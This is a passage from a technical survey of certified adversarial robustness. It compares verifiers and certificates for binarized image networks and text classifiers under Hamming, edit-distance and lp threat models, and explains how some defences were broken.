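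The solver keeps track of how many statements in each count are already true or false. In the three-input example, if the neuron's output has to be 1 and x₁ is 0, both remaining statements must be true, so the solver immediately sets x₂ to 0 and x₃ to 1. If two of the statements are already true, it sets the output to 1 without checking the third. In tests on an MNIST network, these rules made the solver more than a hundred times as fast as the standard solver Jia and Rinard based it on.

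EEV also trains networks to be easier to verify. One technique removes a similar share of the weights from every layer. With it, a small convolutional MNIST network took an average of 0.002 seconds to solve, compared with 756 seconds with an earlier technique that removed about as many weights overall but left the convolutional layers dense. Another technique favours neurons that need only a small count to determine their output. It reduced the average solving time for a larger network from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.9 to 96.3 percent.

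Jia and Rinard then compared their binarized networks with ordinary networks of the same design that other researchers had verified exactly. The table gives the results for the smaller design, as percentages of all test images and average times per image.

| Data and l-infinity budget | Binarized: proved robust | Ordinary: proved robust | Binarized: time | Ordinary: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.3% | 94.3% | 0.02 s | 5.5 s |
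| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.4% | 80.7% | 0.01 s | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.1% | 45.9% | 0.03 s | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.9% | 20.3% | 0.03 s | 61 s |

EEV was hundreds to thousands of times as fast, but its binarized networks were less robust in all four cases, by 20 percentage points in one. With a larger design, the binarized networks did better at the higher budget on each dataset. On MNIST, this was at least partly because the ordinary network's verifier timed out on 24 percent of images.

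Exact verification also shows how many vulnerable images an attack can miss. One binarized CIFAR-10 network classified 22.8 percent of images correctly under PGD, but only 11.1 percent were robust. Jia and Rinard traced the gap to poor gradients. The true derivative of a binary output is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has to use a substitute.

All of EEV's published results are for l-infinity changes, so its solving times may not carry over to Hamming distance. An l-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, while a Hamming budget is a single large constraint that counts changes across all pixels. But a small Hamming budget can fix the outputs of many neurons from the start. With binary inputs and weights of 1 or −1, each flip changes a first-layer sum by exactly 1. If the sum is at least k above the neuron's threshold, k flips cannot switch the neuron off.

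### Solvers for Hamming distance

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) uses a general form of this idea. The method goes through the network layer by layer, solving a small integer program to find neurons whose output stays the same under every permitted input change. Fixing these neurons makes the full problem easier, and the method could verify robustness to larger changes than earlier integer-programming methods in the same time.

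Their tests mostly use the l1 norm, which equals the Hamming distance for binary inputs. With grey levels between 0 and 1, a change to k pixels has an l1 norm of at most k. A proof for an l1 budget of k therefore covers every change to k pixels, but it also has to rule out many other changes.

Yang and colleagues define robustness by Hamming distance. Like EEV, their solver handles counts directly, but it also produces a proof that a separate program can check. They point out that tools in the annual competition for neural-network verifiers have repeatedly given wrong answers. Their checker exposed a mistake in their own solver during development. They produced checked proofs for 99 percent of the benchmark queries that have no adversarial example, compared with 62 percent for the best earlier method.

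Yang and colleagues argue that counting adversarial examples can be more useful than checking whether any exist, because some almost always do. For a 100-bit input, 166,751 inputs lie within three bit flips, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether one of them fools the network or half of them do. Their method estimates the number with a stated confidence and produced checked results for 86 percent of counting queries.

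*BDD4BNN* (2021) counts adversarial examples exactly by turning the network into binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests. Its experiments cover four binarized networks, ten images and Hamming distances of two to four. It can also compute the largest Hamming distance within which no adversarial example exists. This certified radius is exactly one less than the minimum distance an attacker needs.

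### Why the worst cases stay hard

Binary weights don't make verification easy in general. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a binarized network give a certain output. They show that such a network can represent any Boolean formula. With 1 for true and −1 for false, for example, the neuron

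sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2)

computes "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", because the sum is negative only when all three inputs are −1. A second kind of neuron combines such clauses with "and". A fast method for every binarized network would therefore also solve every Boolean formula quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

Goyal and Dutta verify robustness to occlusion, where an attacker covers a rectangular part of an image. If the attacker can choose the value of each covered pixel separately, deciding whether the network is robust is NP-complete. If all covered pixels must have the same grey level, the problem takes only polynomial time. As that grey level rises, each first-layer neuron switches at most once, so a network with 500 such neurons can behave in at most 501 different ways for each position of the rectangle. The verifier tests one grey level for each of these behaviours. For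 a 5 × 5 square on an MNIST image, this takes fewer than 300,000 evaluations of the network.

These theorems are not stated in terms of Hamming distance, but the hardness result still applies when the budget can be as large as the number of input positions. The attacker can then reach every possible input, so verification includes the original NP-complete problem as a special case. For binary inputs of n bits and a fixed budget of k flips, trying every change takes polynomial time because the number of changes grows roughly like nᵏ. This is already impractical for five flips among 784 bits.

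## Text, where insertions and deletions also count

The verifiers in the previous section assume that attacks leave every input position in place. In text, adding one letter at the start shifts all the others, so comparing two texts position by position can greatly overstate how different they are. For example, "abcdef" and "xabcde" differ in all six positions, but inserting an x at the front and deleting the f at the end turns the first into the second.

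Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. A program can compute it by comparing the first symbols. If they match, it drops both and continues with the rest. If they differ, it tries each of the three operations, finds the edit distance between the remaining sequences, and adds one to the smallest result. When one sequence runs out, each symbol left in the other counts as one edit.

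For texts of equal length, the edit distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, because replacing each differing symbol turns one text into the other. A certificate for three edits therefore covers every substitution of up to three symbols, but a Hamming certificate doesn't cover even one insertion. Allowing insertions as well as substitutions roughly doubles the number of texts that one edit can produce. With an alphabet of V symbols, one substitution can turn a text of n symbols into n(V − 1) others, and one insertion can turn it into (n + 1)(V − 1) + 1.

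### Characters, words and tokens

The number of edits also depends on the unit being counted. Changing "good" to "goood" is one edit in characters or words but may be several in tokens, because a language model's tokenizer often stores a common word as a single token and splits a misspelt one into unrelated pieces.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens random errors change in five families of tokenizers. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7. In a sentence-similarity test with 10 percent of characters replaced at random, a model that reads single characters kept 70 percent of its original score, compared with 49 to 55 percent for three models that use ordinary tokens. At equal token distance, a word edit shifted a model's internal representation about three times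 as much as a character edit, so the number of changed tokens doesn't fully explain an edit's effect.

Tokens can change even when the text stays the same. A tokenizer might store "revolution" as one token, but "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" spell the same word. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small Llama language model on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. Its accuracy fell from 94.0 to 64.2 percent when they split the questions into tokens at random, and to 6.1 percent when they searched for harmful splits. Training on random splits raised accuracy against the harmful splits to 69.6 percent. An attacker who can only type text can't choose the splits directly, but a typo also makes the tokenizer break a word into unfamiliar pieces. To withstand a few character edits, a model may therefore need to withstand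 many more token edits.

### Certificates for lists of similar words

The earliest certificates for text cover word substitutions but not insertions or deletions. They let the attacker replace any number of words, each with a word from its own fixed list. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculate that a typical film review in the IMDB collection has about 10³¹ permitted versions.

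Interval bound propagation can cover all the permitted word substitutions together because a network represents each word as a vector. For each position, the method finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all permitted words, then propagates the boxes through the network as interval bounds. Suppose "good", "great" and "fine" have the vectors (0.8, 0.3), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). The box runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. If the network adds the two coordinates, the three words score 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, but the box gives a lower bound of 0.6, which comes from the corner (0.5, 0.1) and doesn't correspond to any word.

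*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) points out that the looseness gets worse when similar words have distant vectors. Using word vectors that place synonyms closer together let it verify up to 33.2 percent more examples. Jia and colleagues instead train the network to minimise the upper bound on its loss, which also arranges the word vectors so that the boxes fit tightly. Their best IMDB model classified 75 percent of reviews correctly under attack, compared with 8 percent after ordinary training and 35 percent after training on randomly altered reviews.

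*SAFER* (2020) uses randomized smoothing instead. It randomly replaces words with others from their lists of allowed substitutes and certifies the majority vote of the network's predictions on the resulting texts, so it needs only the network's outputs. It can therefore certify BERT, a large language model that the earlier interval methods couldn't handle, and it reached a certified accuracy of 87.35 percent on IMDB.

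All these guarantees depend on the synonym list. Jia and colleagues started from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed to keep opposites apart. They removed distant neighbours and replacements that a language model scored as implausible in the sentence. They assumed that every combination of the remaining replacements kept the original label. But words with nearby vectors can differ in meaning, and small shifts in meaning can add up when many words change. The list may also omit real synonyms, which the certificate then doesn't cover. *S-GBT* (2026), a more recent certificate, still defines synonyms as nearest neighbours.

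Without a list of allowed substitutions, any word can appear at any position, so interval bounds need a box at each position that contains every word vector. Together, these boxes cover every text of the same length, even if only one word may change, because separate boxes can't limit how many positions change at once.

### Certificates from random deletion

Random deletion is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes each word of a text independently with probability p. It does not require a list of allowed word substitutions. It can handle insertions, deletions and substitutions because deleting words can reduce the original and the edited text to the same shorter text.

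Suppose the top class has a share μ of the votes on the original text, and the attacker makes one edit:

- **Substitution.** As with masking, the vote can't change on copies in which the noise removes the affected word, so the top class keeps at least μ − (1 − p).
- **Insertion.** With probability p, the noise deletes the new word and leaves an ordinary noisy copy of the original. The top class therefore keeps at least pμ.
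- **Deletion.** The shortened text produces the same copies as the original does when the noise deletes that word. Those copies make up a fraction p of the original's copies. The rest can account for at most 1 − p of the votes, so the top class keeps at least (μ − (1 − p))/p.

The same reasoning limits how much the runner-up can gain. The table uses a deletion rate of 90 percent and vote shares of 95 and 5 percent. The last column gives the certified radius for an attacker who can make only that kind of edit.

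| Edit | Top class after one edit, at least | Runner-up after one edit, at most | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 85.0% | 15.0% | 5 |
| Insertion | 85.5% | 14.5% | 6 |
| Deletion | 94.4% | 5.6% | 21 |

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, prove that substitutions give the lowest bound for any mixture of r edits. Intuitively, a substitution both removes a word that may have supported the correct class and adds one that may oppose it. If g is the gap between the top two vote shares, the certified radius for all kinds of edits is

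⌊ log(1 − g/2) / log p ⌋

Independent token masking gives the same formula if p is the masking rate, but its certificate covers only substitutions. With equal votes, random deletion therefore gives the same radius while protecting against more kinds of edits. The theorem compares worst-case bounds, though, and an insertion may still do more damage to a particular classifier than a substitution.

A unanimous vote has a gap of 1, so the radius can't exceed log(1/2) / log p. This limit is 3 words at a deletion rate of 80 percent, 6 at 90 percent and 13 at 95 percent. Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, the word-masking method. They trained both on top of RoBERTa, a language model, and computed each certificate from 4,000 noisy copies at 95 percent confidence. The table shows the best of three deletion or masking rates for each dataset.

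| Task | Average words | Rate | Accuracy without smoothing | CERT-ED: accuracy, median radius | RanMASK: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 93.9%, 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 | 86.9%, 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 | 97.7%, 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 | 97.9%, 6 |
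| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1%, 8 | 90.1%, 7 |

CERT-ED counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of words, while RanMASK counts only substitutions, so the same radius doesn't mean the same protection for both. For spam and unreliable news, CERT-ED's median certified radius of 6 is already the maximum possible at the deletion rate used. Deleting 99 percent of the words raised the median for spam to 25, but accuracy fell to 84.2 percent.

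CERT-ED's broader certificate didn't always mean better results against actual attacks. Under an attack that inserts words into film reviews, RanMASK classified 81.9 percent of the reviews correctly and CERT-ED 71.1 percent. Huang and colleagues attribute such results to their ten-minute limit per attack. CERT-ED runs about three times as fast as RanMASK, so an attacker can try more changes against it in that time.

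A single deletion rate doesn't suit all texts, because long ones can usually lose a larger share of their words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length so that about the same number of words remains. If 23 words should remain, the rate is 90 percent for a 230-word text and 95 percent for a 460-word one. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. Computing the certificate therefore requires checking every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The method and a tuned version of it increased the mean certified radius by more than 50 percent on average, while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

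### LipsLev

Certificates from random deletion hold with a stated confidence and require thousands of network evaluations. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, which gives a deterministic guarantee after one evaluation. It uses a Lipschitz constant G, which limits how much one character edit can change the margin. If the margin is 7 and G is 3, two edits can lower the margin by at most 6, so the certified radius is 2.

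LipsLev applies to convolutional classifiers that read one character at a time. A convolutional layer slides a short window along the text and computes the same weighted sums at each position. The classifier adds up the results from all the windows. An insertion changes the contents of only the few windows near it. Later windows shift, but their contents stay the same and their order doesn't affect the total.

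To find G, LipsLev follows the effect of one edit through the network:

1. Each character becomes a vector. An insertion or deletion costs the length of that vector, and a substitution costs the distance between the old and new vectors. The largest such cost limits the effect of any edit.
2. The convolutional layer can multiply this effect by at most the sum of the sizes of its weight matrices, with one matrix for each position in the window.
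3. The ReLU and the sum over windows can't increase it.
4. The final layer can multiply it by at most the size of the difference between two classes' weights.

Multiplying these limits gives G. Between layers, the method needs a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors, which uses the costs in the first step. This distance equals ordinary edit distance when each vector has a single 1 and the method measures size by the largest entry.

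Ordinary training makes G far too large for certification. On short film-review excerpts, G was between 129 and 2,850, and LipsLev verified none of the excerpts. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, so that one edit can change the margin by at most 1 and the certified radius is at least the margin, rounded down. This restriction lowered accuracy on the excerpts from 86–89 percent to 63–67 percent. Always guessing the more common class would give about 56 percent.

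On AG-News, the best version of LipsLev classified 74.80 percent of texts correctly. It verified 38.80 percent as robust at distance 1 and 13.93 percent at distance 2. Testing every single-character edit showed that the network was robust on 62.07 percent at distance 1, so verification missed more than a third of the robust texts. At distance 2, the network still classified 46.47 percent of texts correctly under attack, so the true figure is between 13.93 and 46.47 percent.

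LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, while trying every single edit took 29 seconds. An interval method adapted to handle insertions and deletions took 32 seconds and verified 29.10 percent at distance 1. It was slower than trying every edit because it also had to run the network's first layers on as many as 85,686 altered texts. Across four datasets, the published times show that LipsLev was roughly 900 to 138,000 times faster than trying every edit, or three to five orders of magnitude, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it as four to seven orders of magnitude faster.

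The experiments use only one convolutional layer, although the theorem allows more. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind modern language models, because there is no general limit on how fast their output can change. Covering a model with a tokenizer would also require a limit on how many tokens one character edit can alter. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on this family of methods, describes LipsLev as a first step towards such certificates for language.

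### One sentence under four guarantees

The table shows which altered versions of a positive review, "the film was good", each guarantee covers. In this hypothetical example, a word-list certificate holds and lets "film" become "movie" and "good" become "great". RanMASK and CERT-ED each certify one word edit, and LipsLev certifies one character edit.

| Altered sentence | Word list | RanMASK | CERT-ED | LipsLev |
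|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was great | yes | yes | yes | no |
| the movie was great | yes | no | no | no |
| the film was goood | no | yes | yes | yes |
| thefilm was good | no | no | no | yes |
| the film was not good | no | no | yes | no |
| the film was bad | no | yes | yes | no |

None of these guarantees covers every change that the others cover. Deleting a single space between two words falls outside CERT-ED's radius because it counts as two word edits, a replacement and a deletion. Inserting "not" is one word edit but four character edits, counting the space.

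A certificate that covers the last two rows would guarantee that negative reviews are classified as positive, so an accurate sentiment classifier shouldn't have a radius of one word on this sentence. Huang and colleagues point out that a single adjective can determine the sentiment of a text, while fake-news detection usually depends on the whole text.

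## How the choice of threat model changes the verdict

The four text guarantees cover different versions of the same sentence, and tests of an image network can likewise give opposite results under different threat models. A network that withstands slight changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker replaces a dozen pixels. A claim that one network is more robust than another therefore means little unless it specifies which changes the attacker can make.

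### Four kinds of training under the same attack

Zhong and Liu tested sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 against networks that included some trained under each of the four measures. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, with a range where they tested several networks. They trained a separate sTRADES network for each test budget.

| Training and budget | Networks | No attack | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
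|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4 | 22.6–25.0 | 11.3–13.0 | 5.3–6.7 |
| l2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2 | 30.6–43.8 | 13.8–25.5 | 4.9–14.1 |
| l1, 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7 | 43.2–45.9 | 28.0–29.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| l0 (sTRADES) | 3 | 89.8–90.3 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 61.7 |

The training budgets help explain this order. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each colour value only slightly, and an l2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change a single value by at most half its range. An l1 attacker with a budget of 12 can replace four colour pixels, so networks trained against it have at least seen changes that resemble those in the test. Zhong and Liu add that the l1 norm is the tightest convex approximation to the l0 norm and that l1 attacks tend to be fairly sparse.

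The l1-trained networks were also the least accurate on unaltered images. The best l2-trained network was more than 15 points more accurate than one of them on unaltered images, but only slightly more accurate with 10 changed pixels. The gap between training methods was clearer on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy with 10 changed pixels was 6.1 to 11.6 percent after l-infinity training, 17.3 to 18.5 percent after l1 training and 50.2 percent for sTRADES.

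The order is the same when changes are counted by entry instead of by pixel. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, the σ-zero attack had to change the fewest entries on an l-infinity-trained network, more on an l2-trained one, and the most on two l1-trained ones.

### Features that resist one attack but not another

Resistance to one kind of change can even require weakness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple classification problem. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

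- One strong feature usually equals the label and otherwise equals its opposite.
- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. One weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. The sum of all of them has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time.

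An l-infinity attacker who can move every value by 0.06 reverses the means of all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1 but move the sum of the weak features by only 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the l-infinity attacker and fails against the l1 attacker, while the reverse is true of a classifier that uses the weak features.

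Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. If the label is +1 and the l-infinity attacker reverses the weak features, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If the label is −1 and the l1 attacker reverses the strong feature, the input has the same pattern. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least one half, which is no better than always answering +1. The l1 attacker changes only one position, so the same argument applies to an l0 attacker with a budget of 1.

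Tramèr and Boneh point out that real data is much more complicated than this, and on CIFAR-10 they found a milder conflict. They allowed l-infinity changes of up to 4/255 or l1 changes of up to 7.84. A network trained only against l-infinity changes reached 71.0 percent robust accuracy under those changes, and one trained only against l1 changes reached 66.2 percent under l1 changes. The next table shows the results when the attacker could choose either kind of change for each image.

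| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 53.1% |
| The more harmful of the two for each image | 61.1% |

The best result one could hope for was 66.2 percent, and defending against both attacks gave a result about five points lower. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that restarting the attacks from random points might lower such figures. However, Tramèr and Boneh describe using 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

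On MNIST the conflict was worse, partly because training left networks with weaknesses that gradient attacks missed. The first layer of a network trained against l-infinity changes of 0.3 had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an l-infinity attacker can't raise them past this threshold, but a pixel attacker can by setting a pixel to 1. A gradient attack misses this change because the gradient with respect to a pixel is zero when the pixel is 0.

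Training against l1, l2 and l-infinity gradient attacks together produced the same kind of threshold. The network seemed robust to l1 and l2 changes, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50 percent.

### Rounding pixels to black or white

A defender can also add such a threshold by hand. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) rounded every pixel below 0.5 to black and the rest to white. They compared an ordinary network, a network with this rounding and a well-known network trained against l-infinity changes. They also tested their own method, analysis by synthesis, which learns to generate images of each digit and picks the digit whose generator best fits the input. The table gives accuracy in percent under their combined attacks and the median number of pixel changes needed to fool each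 model.

| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity, 0.3 | l2, 1.5 | 12 pixels | Median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| Network with rounding | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 | 11 |
| l-infinity-trained network | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 | 4 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 | 22 |
| Analysis by synthesis with rounding | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 | 36 |

A different defense is most robust under each of the three threat models. The ranking also depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. With a limit of 0.3, the l-infinity-trained network is ahead of analysis by synthesis with rounding, but Schott and colleagues point out that a limit of 0.35 would have reversed the order.

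Rounding pixels to 0 or 1 removes most l-infinity attacks on MNIST. An attacker who can move a pixel by 0.3 can change its rounded value only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and few MNIST pixels do. Rounding gives no direct protection against pixel flips, because a pixel flipped from 0 to 1 is still 1 after rounding.

Rounding can also make l2 attacks easier, because the attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5 to turn it white. Flipping k black pixels then takes an l2 distance of 0.5√k instead of √k, which may be why accuracy under l2 attacks fell from 8 to 3 percent.

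The reason accuracy under 12 pixel changes doubled is less clear. The median rose only from 9 to 11 pixels, and both figures come mainly from Pointwise, the greedy attack that may miss smaller changes. Stronger attacks might reduce or remove the difference. The two versions of analysis by synthesis also seem to be the MNIST classifiers that random search later fooled more than half the time by changing 12 pixels.

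The l-infinity-trained network was less robust to pixel changes than the ordinary one, whereas on CIFAR-10 l-infinity training helped a little. The learned threshold may explain this difference. On nearly black-and-white images, a network can become robust to small changes by filtering them out, without becoming less sensitive to large ones. Colour photographs contain values across the whole range, so a threshold is much less useful there.

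### Thermometer encoding

In 2018, Buckman and colleagues proposed a finer kind of rounding, called thermometer encoding, which also works on photographs. It replaces each colour value with a row of bits. With ten levels, bit number k is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to stop the network from responding almost linearly to small changes. The encoding alone seemed to give 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity changes of up to 0.031.

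Thermometer encoding changes in steps, so its derivative is zero or undefined and an ordinary gradient attack fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that runs the real encoding forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Under this attack, a network with thermometer encoding was not measurably more robust than an ordinary one. Adversarial training reached 50 percent accuracy without the encoding and did worse with it. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) also broke the defence, by training substitute networks to imitate it and using their gradients.

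The encoding in effect turns an l-infinity attack into a Hamming attack with a large budget. The codes for two values differ by one bit for each level between them. With levels 0.1 apart, a change of 0.031 can cross at most one level, so it flips at most one bit per colour value. But the attacker can change all 3,072 colour values. If the values were evenly spread, roughly 60 percent would be close enough to a level to cross it, and the attacker could flip about 1,800 bits. Rounding works better on MNIST because few pixels are near the only threshold.

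### Converting one guarantee into another

A certificate for one norm sometimes covers changes measured in another. If every entry lies between 0 and 1, changing k entries gives a perturbation with an l1 norm of at most k and an l2 norm of at most √k. An l1 certificate with radius R therefore covers R changed entries, rounded down, and an l2 certificate covers R², rounded down. An l-infinity certificate with a radius below 1 covers no bit flips, because each flip changes an entry by 1.

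Most l2 certificates come from randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula for the radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the top class's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.999 and p₂ = 0.001, the radius is 0.25 × (3.09 + 3.09), or about 1.55. Changing two entries by 1 each moves the input a distance of √2, or 1.41, and changing three moves it √3, or 1.73, so the radius covers two changed entries but not three.

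The table shows how quickly the required vote share rises with σ = 0.5 if all other votes go to the runner-up.

| Changed entries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest l2 distance | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Vote share needed | 97.7% | 99.77% | 99.973% | 99.997% |

A colour pixel has three entries, and changing all three can move an image further than an l2 radius of 1.55, so that radius doesn't cover an arbitrary change to one pixel. If the classifier assigned all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, a 99.9 percent confidence limit would give a radius of about 1.9, which covers one pixel. Random masking achieved a median certified radius of seven pixels on CIFAR-10. More noise would increase the l2 radius if the same share of copies were assigned to the top class, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

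The same l2 certificate does much better against faint changes to the whole image. Changing all 3,072 entries by e gives an l2 norm of e√3072, so a radius of 1.55 covers changes of up to about 7/255 per entry, which is almost the standard l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10.

Cullen and colleagues state the general rule for l_p norms, including l_∞. An l_p certificate of radius r covers every l_q change of size r if q is smaller than p. If q is larger, the guaranteed radius shrinks by a factor of d^(1/q − 1/p) for an input with d entries. Their rule does not apply to the l0 norm. Without a limit on the range of each entry, a change to one entry could have any l2 size.

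An l0 certificate also does not convert into an l-infinity certificate. A certificate for 100 changed entries gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes every entry of a photograph by 1/255. On continuous inputs, the two certificates therefore cover different attackers, and a system exposed to both attackers needs both certificates.

### Whether l1 attacks can stand in for l0

An l1 attack is a poor replacement for an l0 attack, even though an l1 certificate can replace an l0 certificate. Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with Elastic-Net, an attack that searches for a small l1 change. The table gives the median number of entries each attack changed.

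| Network | Elastic-Net | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained | 90 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, l2-trained | 360 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, l1-trained A | 800 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, l1-trained B | 768 | 20 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 460 | 5 |

Measuring l0 robustness with Elastic-Net would greatly overestimate it, and would make the l1-trained network A appear almost nine times as robust as the l-infinity-trained one instead of three times.

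An l1 attack often doesn't need large changes to individual entries. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l1 budget fixed and limited how far each entry could move. They ran three l1 attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained network, for 18 settings in all. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet.

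The cap for each setting was the tightest one that kept at least 95 percent of the uncapped attack's success. It was never higher than 32/255, and the median attack kept 97 percent of its success. The 97 percent is partly a result of the selection rule, so the low caps are more informative. With a budget of 4, an uncapped attacker could use the whole budget on four entries, while an attacker capped at 32/255 would have to change at least 32 entries to use it all.

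Shirian and colleagues also measured the effective support, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which equals k if k entries all change by the same amount. Its median nearly tripled under the chosen caps. But ordinary l1 attacks already spread their changes without a cap. One such attack on a CIFAR-10 network had a median effective support of about 37 entries, although changing four could have used up the budget.

The attack has to respect the cap during the search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations to 16/255, one attack's success rate fell to 46.7 percent and another's to 3.8 percent. When the search used the same cap throughout, the rates were 92.2 and 91.9 percent. The clipped perturbations had relied on large changes, but other perturbations worked almost as well without them.

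Robust networks gave less consistent results. On l-infinity-trained transformers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one attack lost more than 5 percent of its success under every cap tested, including 64/255. This makes sense, since these networks were trained against small changes to every pixel. But a different attack on the same ImageNet network lost no success at 4/255.

The attacks also missed many adversarial examples. On an ImageNet transformer, one attack succeeded 63.5 percent of the time without a cap and 78.8 percent with a cap of 32/255, even though every adversarial example allowed under the cap is also allowed without it. Comparing capped attacks with such a weak uncapped one can understate how much the caps limit an attacker.

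In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) asked which norm produces the sparsest changes. They attacked nine types of network on four image collections, using values of p from 1 to 2. For each p, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They measured sparsity by how unevenly the total change was divided among the entries, much as economists measure income inequality.

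Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, not at p = 1. But the comparison used one algorithm at p = 1 and another for all larger values, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the l1 norm is worse at producing sparse changes. Sparsity changed sharply between p = 1 and p = 1.01, where the norms are almost identical, so the choice of algorithm clearly affected the result.

After adversarial training, attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is especially effective against sparse attacks. Their evidence supports this for attackers whose total change to the image is limited, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can replace 20 pixels completely. Such an attacker fooled the l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks on most images.

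### When the true label changes

All these comparisons assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the permitted set, which may not hold even in a small Hamming ball. Closing the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 can turn it into a 9. If the gap is five pixels wide and the stroke two pixels thick, this means changing ten pixels, fewer than the 12 that Schott and colleagues allowed. A classifier with a certified radius of ten pixels on the 4 would have to label the resulting 9 a 4 as well.

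*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) turns this problem into an attack. An invariance attacker looks for a change that alters the true label but not the model's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial attack. The paper demonstrates such attacks on provably robust models. The robustness proofs are correct, but they guarantee that the model keeps its original prediction, which is wrong for the altered images.

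An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), showed people l0 and l-infinity versions of 100 MNIST images. It also gives the simple example of a classifier that rounds pixels to black or white, which withstands l-infinity changes of up to about 0.5. An attacker can fade the old strokes to just above 0.5 and draw new ones just below it. A person then sees a different digit, but rounding restores the original image and the classifier confidently gives the old answer.

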